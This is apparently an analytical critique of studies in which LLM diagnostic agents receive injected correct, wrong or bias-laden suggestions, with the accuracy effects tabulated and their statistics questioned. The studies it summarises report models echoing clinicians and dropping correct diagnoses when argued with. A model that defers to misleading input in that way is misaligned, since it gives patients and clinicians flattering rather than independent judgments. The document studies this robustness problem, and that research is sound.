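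A larger sample would help more than a better test. In the scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues examined, the mid-p test needed about 43 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 percentage points, and about 104 pairs for a difference of 15 points. They warn that these averages are unsuitable for planning a particular study, but the figures give an idea of scale. An experiment with 50 cases can detect a suggestion that changes one diagnosis in four, but it will usually miss one that changes one in 16.

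The evidence from the breakdowns by patient group is weaker still. After incorrect suggestions, accuracy was 61.5% for female patients (roughly 16 of 26) and 37.0% for male patients (roughly 10 of 27), and Liu and colleagues infer that the female patients' cases are less prone to drift. But there is no baseline for either group, and accuracy for female patients was slightly higher after incorrect suggestions than after correct ones (57.7%), so noise is the likelier explanation for the gap.

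### How much a correct suggestion gives away

Unlike a real colleague, the priming agent knows the correct diagnosis, so its correct suggestions can reveal part of it. In the transcript about the swelling on the neck, the priming agent suggested "cutaneous cysts", and the correct diagnosis was an epidermoid cyst. Because only a few kinds of cutaneous cyst are common, a doctor agent that accepted the hint had little left to work out.

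The priming agent's instructions conflict on how explicit its hints may be. A general instruction forbids it to state the correct diagnosis explicitly, but the instruction for correct suggestions tells it to "suggest the correct diagnosis with its subcategory". The sample message in the article names both pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia. If some of the real messages named only a broad specialty and others named the disease itself, the 56% and 60% figures average over hints of very different strength.

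The reasons given for a suggested diagnosis can reveal more than the diagnosis itself. In another transcript, a 48-year-old woman has a fast-growing breast lump, and the message suggests breast tumours, which any doctor would already be considering. The reasons add that her features call for evaluation of "uncommon but potentially aggressive" tumours, and the word "uncommon" is the real hint. The sample message about pneumonia cites a raised white cell count and chest x-ray findings. A doctor agent that had not yet ordered those tests would receive the results with the advice.

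The gain is surprisingly small given this help. In the baseline run, the doctor agent ranked the correct diagnosis first in 25 of the 50 cases and in the top five in 39. So in 14 cases it had listed the right disease and only needed to rank it first. A trusted hint at the right subcategory should have corrected most of these, but the net gain was three cases without reasons and five with them. Perhaps many hints were vague, or the right disease shared its subcategory with stronger candidates. The doctor agent may also have discounted the message. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the totals alone.

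One check would be to have another model guess the disease from the main complaint and the hint alone, which would measure how much each hint reveals. An evaluator could also examine whether the doctor agent reaches the diagnosis from evidence or just repeats it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* does this with a separate prompt for "diagnosis echoing". A more realistic colleague would see only what the doctor agent has seen and offer an honest opinion, which the researchers could sort into right and wrong afterwards.

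### The "human" interventions came from a model

GPT-4.1 wrote the messages that Liu and colleagues call human interventions. Most use the same pattern, "I think you should consider" followed by a specialty and a subcategory. The doctor agent's published instructions don't mention a colleague or explain whose opinion the message is.

The model that writes the suggestions knows the correct diagnosis, which matters most when it has to write an incorrect one. A doctor who is wrong has usually been misled by something in the case, so the error tends to be plausible. The model can choose a diagnosis nowhere near the correct one, such as diabetes for a patient with rectal bleeding. The small loss of accuracy after incorrect suggestions may therefore be due as much to weak suggestions as to a robust doctor agent.

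A larger experiment with the same model supports this explanation. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 1,273 multiple-choice MedQA questions, then challenged each answer in a follow-up message. Some messages attributed a wrong option to a senior clinician, several colleagues or an answer checker, and told the model to verify it. These messages lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only slightly, from 92.5% to an average of 89.5%. Other messages supplied background information that cast doubt on the correct answer or supported another one, and these lowered its accuracy to an average of 61.7%.

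The two most harmful kinds of passage, which lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.0% and 47.8%, argued for the second most likely option. Manczak and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them to be medically accurate and not to contradict the correct answer. The bare suggestions named a wrong option at random. The passages could therefore have done more harm because they included an argument or because they targeted a more plausible option, and probably both contributed. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding two or three sentences of reasons did not change the effect of a wrong suggestion, possibly because the suggestion was too implausible for any reasons to make it convincing.

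The other models in the follow-up experiment reacted differently. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, fell from 91.2% to 48.6% after bare suggestions, so GPT-4.1's resistance is not typical. Liu and colleagues list their use of a single model as a limitation because it reduces the variety of behavior and leaves the specialist agent without distinct expertise. They also note that GPT-4.1 has no special medical training, that exam-style cases do not capture natural conversation, and that their agents communicate without the lost or garbled information of real handovers, but they do not list the sample size as a limitation.

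It also leaves out a control that Manczak and colleagues included, a neutral request to reconsider. GPT-4.1 was stable under such requests, at 92.0% on average, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 69.6% when a message asked it to remove assumptions beyond the question. For some models, an interruption alone can change the answer. A neutral message at the fault point would have shown how much of each effect came from the suggestion itself.

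### Nine biased suggestions

In a further test on 50 cases, the priming agent wrote incorrect suggestions with reasons that reflected one of nine cognitive biases. The bias instructions come from Hassan and colleagues, who gave them to the doctor agent as standing instructions. In this test, only the priming agent read them, and the doctor agent saw the resulting message. For overconfidence, for example, the priming agent suggested an inflammatory muscle disease for a patient with weak limbs, citing experience with similar cases.

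The last two columns compare the change in top-1 accuracy from each bias as a message with the change that Hassan and colleagues found on MedQA when it was a standing instruction:

| Bias | Names cancer | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | As a message | As a standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 50% | 76% | 78% | | |
| Overconfidence | No | 44% | 72% | 76% | −6 pp | −24 pp |
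| Availability | Yes | 46% | 70% | 72% | −4 pp | −8 pp |
| Status quo | Yes | 46% | 66% | 70% | −4 pp | −12 pp |
| Sunk cost | Yes | 46% | 70% | 72% | −4 pp | −12 pp |
| Premature closure | Yes | 48% | 70% | 74% | −2 pp | −32 pp |
| Confirmation | Yes | 48% | 74% | 80% | −2 pp | −12 pp |
| Anchoring | No | 50% | 74% | 78% | 0 pp | −4 pp |
| Omission | No | 50% | 72% | 76% | 0 pp | −4 pp |
| Representativeness | Yes | 52% | 74% | 78% | +2 pp | −16 pp |

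Liu and colleagues name overconfidence as the most harmful bias and suggest that representativeness, which means judging a case by its resemblance to a textbook picture, may have helped. The overconfidence effect amounts to three cases and the representativeness effect to one. The average across the nine biases is 47.8%, practically the same as the 48% for an incorrect suggestion with reasons and no bias. That condition is the better comparison because every biased message is also an incorrect suggestion with reasons. There is no sign that the biases added to the effect of such a suggestion.

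The nine instructions were fairly similar. Six name cancer, so the priming agent was likely to produce much the same suggestion in different tones. For example, the tumour message for the baby with Hirschsprung disease came from the confirmation bias instruction, which expresses initial confidence that the patient has cancer. Cancer is unlikely for many patients, so the doctor agent can easily dismiss it. The average was 47.7% with the six cancer instructions and 48.0% with the other three. Those three have other problems. The anchoring instruction refers to early chest pain whether or not the patient has any, and the omission instruction concerns a reluctance to treat, which has little to do with finding the diagnosis.

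All nine biased suggestions lowered top-3 accuracy below the 76% baseline, while plain incorrect suggestions reportedly raised it. The biased messages are incorrect suggestions with reasons added, so both should change accuracy in the same direction. Sampling noise could explain the discrepancy, and it would also weaken the case that wrong suggestions usefully widen the list of candidates.

The same nine biases lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points as messages and 13.8 points as standing instructions. Part of this gap is expected, because the doctor agent can set aside an opinion it receives only once. Premature closure, the most damaging standing instruction on MedQA, lowered the score by just 2 points when the doctor agent received it as someone else's hasty opinion.

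The baselines also account for some of the gap. Despite similar set-ups, Hassan and colleagues started from 80% and Liu and colleagues from 50%. Over all 214 cases without suggestions, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 58% in the text and 62% in a table. If the true rate is in that range, 25 random cases would yield 20 or more correct diagnoses only 2% to 5% of the time. The designs differ, since only Liu and colleagues made the doctor agent state a diagnosis every turn, but the difference in baselines strengthens the suspicion that the one from Hassan and colleagues was high by luck. Under the nine standing instructions, the doctor agent of Hassan and colleagues still averaged 66%, higher than that of Liu and colleagues with no bias.

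## Whether the moment and number of injections matter

If fault points are special, the same suggestion should have a larger effect there than at other turns. Liu and colleagues explored this by moving the suggestion between phases of the consultation, repeating it, and changing the rule for choosing the turn. Each comparison used 21 to 25 cases, about half as many as the main experiment.

### Before and after the specialist joins

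In 25 cases, the baseline run had a fault point both in the patient phase, when the doctor agent questions the patient, and in the specialist phase that follows. Liu and colleagues placed the suggestion in one phase or in both:

| Suggestion | Patient phase | Specialist phase | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Correct, with reasons | 64% | 52% | 60% |
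| Incorrect | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 32% | 48% | 36% |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm in the patient phase, where correct diagnoses fell from 15 to 8. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the specialist phase "more fragile to incorrect input", citing its fall to 40–48%. In their abstract, they report a loss of up to 6% from incorrect or biased suggestions. This figure matches the overconfidence result in the 50-case test but leaves out this table's falls of 12 to 28 percentage points.

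A net loss of seven cases is significant at the 0.05 level in the exact McNemar test if at most one case changed from wrong to right (p = 0.016 with none, 0.039 with one). This is the article's clearest evidence of harm from a wrong suggestion. The baseline score may have been high by chance, but comparing correct with incorrect suggestions avoids that problem. Correct suggestions did better in all six such comparisons, by one to nine cases.

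The patient phase may be more vulnerable because a wrong suggestion there can change which evidence the doctor agent collects. In the runs without suggestions, the agent ordered all its tests before the specialist joined, so a later suggestion can only change how it interprets the evidence it already has. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) supports the point about collecting evidence. In a test built from clinical pathways, where early findings determine which questions are worth asking next, final accuracy depended most on how many of the necessary facts the model asked for, and next on whether it asked in the right order. Still, the gap between the two phases after wrong suggestions is only two cases when the suggestions came without reasons and four when they came with reasons.

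The 76% accuracy with correct suggestions in both phases is hard to interpret, because those runs contained two messages instead of one. When the two messages also gave reasons, accuracy fell to 60%, the same as with no suggestion. It's hard to see why a correct argument would cancel the benefit of a correct hint, and chance differences of a few cases are a simpler explanation.

In discussing the transcript about the swelling on the neck, Liu and colleagues also write that the correct suggestion raised accuracy "from a baseline of 32% to 76%". But in their table, 32% is the accuracy after wrong suggestions in the patient phase, and the baseline is 60%.

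### One, two or three suggestions

For the test of repetition, Liu and colleagues chose 25 cases with three fault points each and placed a suggestion at one, two or all three:

| Suggestion | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline, as printed) | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Correct | 55.6% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct, with reasons | 57.1% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect | 44.4% | 44.0% | 36.0% |
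| Incorrect, with reasons | 35.7% | 32.0% | 36.0% |

They conclude that repeated wrong suggestions compound the error. The results for wrong suggestions given without reasons are consistent with this, although the drop from two suggestions to three is only two cases (11 to 9). When reasons were given, accuracy stayed about level. Repeating a correct suggestion brought no clear gain.

The baseline has a more serious problem. Accuracy over 25 cases must be a multiple of 4%, so it cannot be 19.0%. Four correct out of 21 gives 19.0%, and another comparison in the article, between two definitions of a fault point, uses 21 cases and the same baseline, so the figure very probably came from there. The percentages in the column for one suggestion don't fit 25 cases either, and they don't share any plausible sample size (55.6% is five in nine, 35.7% is five in fourteen).

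The gain of up to 40% in the abstract appears to depend on the 19.0% baseline. An increase from 19.0% to 57.1% is a gain of 38 percentage points, and an increase to 60.0% is a gain of 41. The largest top-1 gain in the article's tables that doesn't rely on this baseline is 16 points, from suggestions in both phases. The true baseline for the 25 cases with three fault points is unknown. If it was near the 58% that the doctor agent achieved over all 214 cases, the correct suggestions had almost no effect.

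In the transcript where the doctor agent ignored a suggestion of diabetes, the priming agent made that suggestion three times in identical words. The third message gave the doctor agent no more reason to consider diabetes than the first.

Repetition may work differently when each message proposes something new. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with 17 models on written questions. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. On each later turn, it is given another wrong option and must keep its answer or switch, until no options are left. A case counts as a success only if the model never switches. If each wrong option caused the model to abandon 5% of its remaining correct answers, 0.95³, or 86%, of them would remain after three wrong options.

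This score cannot rise as turns are added, so its decline alone proves little. A comparison with a single question that lists all the options is more informative. On MedQA, accuracy was on average 16.4 percentage points lower when the options came one at a time, and 14 of the 17 models did worse. The loss nearly doubled, to 32.4 points, when Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer and the model had to keep choosing "none of the above".

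On a set of difficult journal cases, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when defending a correct diagnosis but 29.5 points when defending its refusal to pick one. A doctor agent early in a consultation is closer to the second situation, since it often has no diagnosis worth defending yet.

Pressure that adds no new information seems to have most of its effect immediately. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients objected to the diagnosis over three turns. Most changes in the leading diagnosis came at the first objection, and later turns mostly added to these changes.

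### Cases that had already gone wrong

The 21 cases come from a second, ground-truth definition of a fault point, which is a turn at which the working diagnosis is far from the correct one. The usual rule, which Liu and colleagues call drift, compares each working diagnosis with the previous one. If the doctor agent in the Graves' disease example had kept diagnosing panic disorder for ten turns, the drift rule would have flagged none of them, while the ground-truth rule could have flagged all ten. The turns flagged by the ground-truth rule were concentrated in about 20 of the 214 cases. Applying this rule also requires knowing the correct diagnosis, so nobody could use it on a real patient.

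Both definitions were applicable to the same 21 cases, which makes this the article's cleanest comparison of moments:

| Suggestion | At a ground-truth fault point | At a drift fault point |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Correct | 7 | 7 |
| Correct, with reasons | 12 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 7 |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 6 | 6 |

Results differed by at most two cases depending on when the information was injected. Liu and colleagues infer from this difference that ground-truth fault points mark especially unstable steps in the reasoning, but two cases are too few to support that conclusion.

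More surprisingly, the wrong suggestions seem to have helped, with six or seven correct diagnoses instead of four. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their repetition table and explain that even a wrong hint can prompt the doctor agent to re-evaluate, citing the encephalitis transcript. The baseline in that table comes from different cases, so the improvement there may not be real. The improvement in the 21 cases is real, but it has a second possible cause.

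That cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of a group chosen for an extreme result to score closer to average the next time. Suppose a doctor agent has an even chance of solving each of 30 borderline cases. It solves about 15 in a baseline run, and a researcher selects the 15 failures. Their baseline accuracy is 0% because they were selected for failing. If the agent tries them again, it will solve seven or eight, and whatever the researcher added before the second run will appear to have caused the improvement.

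The ground-truth rule selects cases in much the same way, because a working diagnosis far from the truth often becomes a wrong final diagnosis. The problem remains despite the near-zero randomness in these runs. An exact rerun would repeat the failure, but any inserted message changes the text the model continues from, which can turn a borderline failure into a correct diagnosis.

The results in other samples fit this account fairly well. Wrong suggestions raised accuracy where the baseline was 19%. They lowered it by one case in the main experiment's 50 cases, where the baseline was 50%, and substantially in the 25 cases with a baseline of 60%. Re-evaluation should have helped in those samples too, since 40% to 50% of the baseline diagnoses were wrong.

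Regression to the mean doesn't explain the whole rise in correct diagnoses among the 21 cases. When suggestions came with reasons, correct ones led to 10 or 12 correct diagnoses and incorrect ones to six. Selection affects both equally, so the difference of up to six cases (29 percentage points) is a better estimate of what the correct content contributed than the 38-point rise over the baseline. Part of this difference may reflect how much the reasons reveal about the diagnosis.

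### The same moment in every case

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report runs that ignored fault points. The suggestion always came after the doctor agent had finished with the patient and before it consulted the specialist. They give the sample as 1,061 scenarios, but their MedQA collection has only 214 cases, so 1,061 is probably the total over all five conditions. A baseline of 213 cases and 212 for each suggestion add up to exactly that number, and whole numbers of correct diagnoses then reproduce every reported percentage:

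| Suggestion at the fixed moment | Accuracy | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25.4% | 54 of 213 |
| Correct | 28.8% | 61 of 212 |
| Incorrect | 26.9% | 57 of 212 |
| Correct, with reasons | 30.2% | 64 of 212 |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 29.7% | 63 of 212 |

How seriously to take the gains depends on the sample size. The largest gain, 4.8 percentage points, is only ten cases with 212 cases per condition, but would be about 51 with 1,061.

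When suggestions came with reasons, correct ones led to only one more correct diagnosis than incorrect ones. The best evidence for re-evaluation is that even wrong suggestions with reasons raised accuracy. Selection can't explain this gain, because these runs included practically all the cases. The doctor agent also considered the most diagnoses in that condition, an average of 6.5 compared with 5.8 in the baseline. But a net gain of nine cases would be statistically significant on the exact McNemar test only if no more than four diagnoses had changed from right to wrong, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many did.

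The baseline is also strangely low, with the doctor agent finishing at 25.4%. On what appear to be the same cases, it reached 58% to 62% in the other runs without suggestions, and it had the right working diagnosis 43.9% of the time after its first turn. The article doesn't explain the difference. Without an explanation, it isn't safe to compare these small gains with the larger ones at fault points.

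Another appendix table reports accuracy by when the information was injected: 88.3% during the patient interview, 86.2% at the choice of specialist, 86.2% during the specialist consultation and 86.9% at the final diagnosis. Liu and colleagues conclude that timing has a modest effect. However, each figure averages runs with correct and incorrect suggestions, so large gains from the correct ones and large losses from the incorrect ones could cancel out.

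These figures may be top-10 rather than top-1 accuracies, because the doctor agent considered exactly 10.0 diagnoses on average at every moment. Without suggestions, top-10 accuracy was about 82% to 83% at the end of the consultation, much closer to these figures than the top-1 accuracy of 62%. Such a lenient measure would also hide most of the damage from a wrong hint.

### A suggestion at a random turn

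None of these runs tests whether fault points matter by comparing them with the same suggestion injected at a randomly chosen turn of the same case. If a wrong hint lowers accuracy by 10 points both at a fault point and elsewhere, the doctor agent is suggestible in general, and finding the fault points brings no advantage.

The random turn would need to be chosen carefully. Many fault points fall on turns 2, 3 and 11, so an ordinary random draw would usually land later in the interview, making it hard to separate the effect of instability from that of lateness. One solution is to use a turn that is a fault point in another case. If case A has its fault point at turn 3 and case B is steady there, both get their message at turn 3. The messages should also contain no reasons, because reasons written for turn 8 might mention test results that a doctor agent at turn 3 hasn't seen.

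The experiment would also need a neutral control message at each of these turns. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which models receive one clinical fact per turn and decide each time whether to wait or to choose among ten diagnoses. At the same point in a case, the researchers added either a repeat of an earlier fact or an irrelevant remark, such as that the weather is sunny. Neither message contained new information about the patient, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model.

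The random-turn experiment would need many more than 50 cases because it would test for a difference between two small effects. Money and time are unlikely to be obstacles, since Liu and colleagues spent about 150 dollars and 30 hours on all their experiments combined.

### Misleading facts early and late

The best evidence on timing comes from experiments that control the order of the facts. Feng and colleagues split published case reports into individual findings, about 26 per case. Three language models independently marked the turn at which the findings were first enough to identify the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. That turn was, on average, the 21st.

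A misleading finding was added to 318 of these cases, either early in the sequence, just before the decisive turn, or just after it. In one case, X-ray contrast injected into the womb of a woman with infertility has appeared in her bowel, which reveals an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the intestine. The added finding is an inflamed cervix, which she may well have too, but it can't explain how the contrast reached her bowel.

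Each misleading finding had a strong and a weak version in the same format, so comparing the two holds the turn and the interruption constant. Feng and colleagues measured how much more the strong version raised the model's probability for the wrong diagnosis than the weak one did. The median over nine models was 20.2 percentage points for findings injected early, 24.1 just before the decisive turn and 26.1 just after it. The models therefore did not become harder to mislead as evidence accumulated. We can't conclude that they became easier to mislead, because the preceding dialogue was different at each position.

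Early misleading findings also had lasting effects. Once all the true findings had arrived, the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 points more probable after the strong version of the misleading findings than after the weak one. When the models could answer at any point, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points. Qwen3-8B had the smallest loss because it answered so early in nearly every case that its accuracy was already low.

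The order of true facts can change the diagnosis. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings before the decisive turn, between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes changed. Reassigning the letters A to J among the ten options also changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes, so a good part of the order effect may be general instability. Much of the rest comes from models that answer before they have seen all the findings. When the model waited until the decisive turn under both orders, at most 20.6% of outcomes differed.

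Checking early answers makes diagnoses depend much less on the order in which the model receives information. Feng and colleagues built a system that gives the model reference notes on easily confused diseases and accepts a diagnosis only after a separate review supports it with exact quotations from the patient's record. Across five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the system reduced the share of diagnoses that changed with the order from 28.5–44.5% to 0.9–4.5%.

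Laboratory results seem especially likely to trigger an early answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the same true result to turn 2, 5 or 10 of a ten-turn case. GPT-5-mini was instructed to wait for enough information, but it gave its first answer on the turn with the result in 75.0% of cases at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. They describe a pool of 249 cases, but the percentages fit a sample of 36, with 27, 5 and 3 immediate answers.

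The difference between 27 and 5 is too large to be chance, but it exaggerates how much weaker a late result is. GPT-5-mini had already given its first answer in many cases by turn 5, and in even more by turn 10, so a result injected then could not prompt a first answer in those cases. A fair comparison would use the share of immediate answers among cases the model had not yet answered when the result arrived.

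An early answer does less harm if the model can revise it. On the MedQA cases in Fang and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5-mini changed 20.0% of its first answers from wrong to right as more facts came in, and only 1.7% from right to wrong. Those facts were all true, but when a colleague or patient is misleading, later turns can bring further errors as well as corrections.

A bare suggestion may also work differently from a misleading fact. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tracked the probability of the injected answer as a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model worked through a question. In runs where the model ended up choosing that answer, it became the likely choice about a third of the way through the reasoning when the injection was misleading evidence, but only about 70% of the way through when the injection was a suggested answer.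 Models often settle on an answer late anyway, so without comparable runs that had no injection, it's unclear how much of the delay is due to the suggestion.

A late suggestion can still strongly affect the diagnosis. In an experiment in *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models saw all the clinical evidence before anyone proposed a wrong diagnosis. On MedQA cases, their final accuracy averaged 51.5% when a layperson proposed the wrong diagnosis and 29.8% when a clinician proposed the same one.

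## A clinician's reasoning shown to the model

Doctors often form a view of a case before they consult a language model. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany described working out their own diagnoses and then asking a model to verify or challenge them. A model is only useful for this if it doesn't take its answer from the doctor.

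In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, posted in March 2026, Lopez and colleagues tested how far a clinician's reasoning influences models. They gave each model a complete case together with a clinician's written reasoning. The chat exchanges were scripted and had no patient agent, so the model never had to ask about a symptom or order a test. A wrong idea could therefore change only how the model interpreted the evidence it already had. It couldn't lead the model to waste questions, as the tumour suggestion may have done for the baby with Hirschsprung disease.

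### One case, three conditions

The cases are 61 case records that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026. Lopez and colleagues kept the description of each patient and removed the published discussion. The model then had to write a ranked list of three to seven diagnoses and a list of next steps, under one of three conditions:

- Model alone: the model sees only the case.
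- Expert context: the model also sees the diagnoses and next steps that the journal's clinicians considered, including the correct diagnosis.
- Adversarial context: the model sees the same list without the correct diagnosis, and with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose.

In one case the correct diagnosis is pernicious anemia, in which the body fails to absorb vitamin B12. The expert clinician lists it second among six possibilities and recommends measuring B12 and sampling the bone marrow. The adversarial clinician lists only the other five, and recommends high-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a full-body scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets. This clinician leaves out the right answer but doesn't argue for anything false, so "adversarial" is a strong word for it.

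In December 2025 and January 2026, Lopez and colleagues tested eight models in 21 configurations, because several models can reason more or less before they answer. In each condition, each configuration answered every case 20 times, giving 1,220 answers.

The instructions told the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They came from *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a trial with real doctors.

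### The correct diagnosis appears or disappears

After expert context, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and the increase was significant in all 21 configurations. After adversarial context, it appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the decrease was significant in 14 configurations. Across configurations, this change ranged from +0.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning to −29.8 points for GPT-4o.

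The table gives seven of the configurations. For most of them, Lopez and colleagues report older and newer cases separately, and the table combines the two groups:

| Model | Alone | Expert context | Adversarial context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, chat version (2025) | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
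| GPT-5, high reasoning (August 2025) | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 74.3% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning (tested January 2026) | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

The expert's list includes the correct diagnosis, while the adversarial clinician's only omits it, so the averages don't show that good advice has four times the effect of bad advice. A model that copied the clinician's list would include the correct diagnosis in 100% of expert runs and 0% of adversarial runs. A model that added the clinician's ideas to its own would gain from the expert and lose little from the adversarial clinician, unless the extra items pushed the correct diagnosis off a list of at most seven. GPT-4o's results shifted a good part of the way towards copying, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

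The 5.4-point loss may be an underestimate, because some models could have seen the published cases in training and remembered the answers. Lopez and colleagues raise this possibility, and their supplement supports it better than their text suggests. For 17 configurations, they could compare cases from before and after the training cutoff. On average, these configurations scored 0.8 points higher on the newer cases when working alone but 4.1 points lower after adversarial context, so the loss from the clinician's omission was about 4.9 points larger when the model could not have seen the case. The loss was larger on newer cases in 15 of the 17 configurations, though these come from only four model families and share most of their cases.

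Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example. Without extended reasoning, it went from 74.8% to 75.8% on older cases and from 66.0% to 58.5% on newer ones. According to the supplement's text, no model did significantly better on the older cases, but its table marks the difference between older and newer cases as significant for all four Sonnet 4.5 configurations after adversarial context.

Lopez and colleagues also used lists written by real doctors. These came from a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which 28 clinicians wrote 92 assessments of six cases. Twenty-five of the assessments missed the correct diagnosis. For those 25, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 482 of 500 answers without the doctor's list and in 306 of 500 after reading it. Nearly all of the drop came from one case, where the count fell from 162 of 180 answers to 4. In another case, which eight doctors had missed,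 GPT-4o still included the correct diagnosis in all 160 answers after reading their lists.

This unevenness limits what the significance tests can show. Repeating a case 20 times gives a precise estimate of how a model treats that case, but little information about how it treats others. Lopez and colleagues' statistical model allows some cases to be harder than others, but it assumes that the clinician's reasoning multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case.

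### How much of the gain is echoing

A model is echoing when it repeats a clinician's diagnosis or recommendation as if it were the model's own analysis. Some overlap occurs without echoing, because two competent readers of the same case will think of similar diseases. The models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs when working alone, and in 93.5% after reading the expert's list. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

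Everett and colleagues found the same thing with human doctors using a system built on GPT-4. When doctors gave their diagnoses first, all three of their initial diagnoses reappeared in the system's "independent" list in 48% of 29 sampled cases. When the system went first, the two lists overlapped completely in 3% of cases. Agreement from a system that has already seen the doctor's diagnoses therefore partly reflects the doctor's own opinion and shouldn't be taken as independent confirmation.

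Echoing makes the 20.4-point gain from expert context harder to interpret. The expert's list includes the correct diagnosis, so a model that repeats items indiscriminately will repeat the right one too. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from reasoning. All 21 configurations also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which is one sign of reasoning, because choosing among several candidates takes some judgment.

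That judgment may still be easier than it looks, because recognizing the right disease in a list is easier than thinking of it. In an experiment in *ROUNDS*, three models answered a case and then received a message naming either a wrong diagnosis alone or both the wrong and the right one. The message didn't include how many clinicians favored each diagnosis. Final accuracy was 7.9 to 56.3 points higher when the message named both.

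Lopez and colleagues could use the answers they already have to test whether the model chooses among the expert's diagnoses or copies them. Each expert list contains the correct diagnosis and several wrong ones, and the model alone will have omitted some of each. If, after seeing the list, it adds the omitted correct diagnoses far more often than the omitted wrong ones, it is choosing, while similar rates would suggest copying.

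### Arguing with the model

In a second experiment, the clinician argued for one diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues continued the expert-condition conversations in which the model had listed the correct diagnosis, and asked the model to pick the most likely diagnosis. The share of correct picks ranged from 38.1% for Llama 3.3 to 68.0% for Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning.

The clinician then disagreed with the model, arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly. If the model had picked correctly, the clinician argued for a distractor, a wrong diagnosis the researchers had chosen beforehand. In the anemia case, the distractor was cold agglutinin disease, in which antibodies destroy red blood cells, and the clinician supported it with five findings from the patient's record. The model had to review the argument and give a final diagnosis.

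Two rates describe the outcome:

corrigibility = wrong diagnoses that the model corrects / wrong diagnoses at the start

resilience = correct diagnoses that the model keeps / correct diagnoses at the start

Lopez and colleagues call the complement of resilience susceptibility, the share of correct diagnoses that the model gives up. A model that could tell good arguments from bad ones would have high corrigibility and low susceptibility, so the difference between them is a rough measure of discrimination:

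| Model | Corrected when wrong | Misled when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 pp |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct (2025) | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 pp |
| GPT-5, chat version (2025) | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 pp |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (August 2025) | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 pp |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking (2025) | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 pp |

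GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agree with almost any clinician whose reasoning they are shown. Lopez and colleagues call the models at the other extreme dogmatic. That word is a little too strong for GPT-5 with reasoning, which was about four times as likely to move towards the correct diagnosis as away from it.

Its low corrigibility may also have a reasonable explanation. Every error in this experiment concerns a diagnosis that both the clinician and the model had listed, but that the model had ranked below another. The case description also ends before some of the tests that settled the diagnosis. A model that keeps its original answer may therefore have weighed the evidence reasonably, and it might respond better when shown a diagnosis it had overlooked.

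GPT-5's corrigibility is almost the same at all four reasoning settings, from minimal to high (26.3% to 27.5%). The large difference is between these settings and the chat version, which is a different version of the model rather than the same one with reasoning turned off. Lopez and colleagues attribute this difference to more reasoning, but their figures suggest another cause. Claude Opus 4.5 allows a cleaner comparison because extended reasoning can be switched on and off in the same model. Switching it on with a large allowance raised susceptibility from 33.9% to about 43%.

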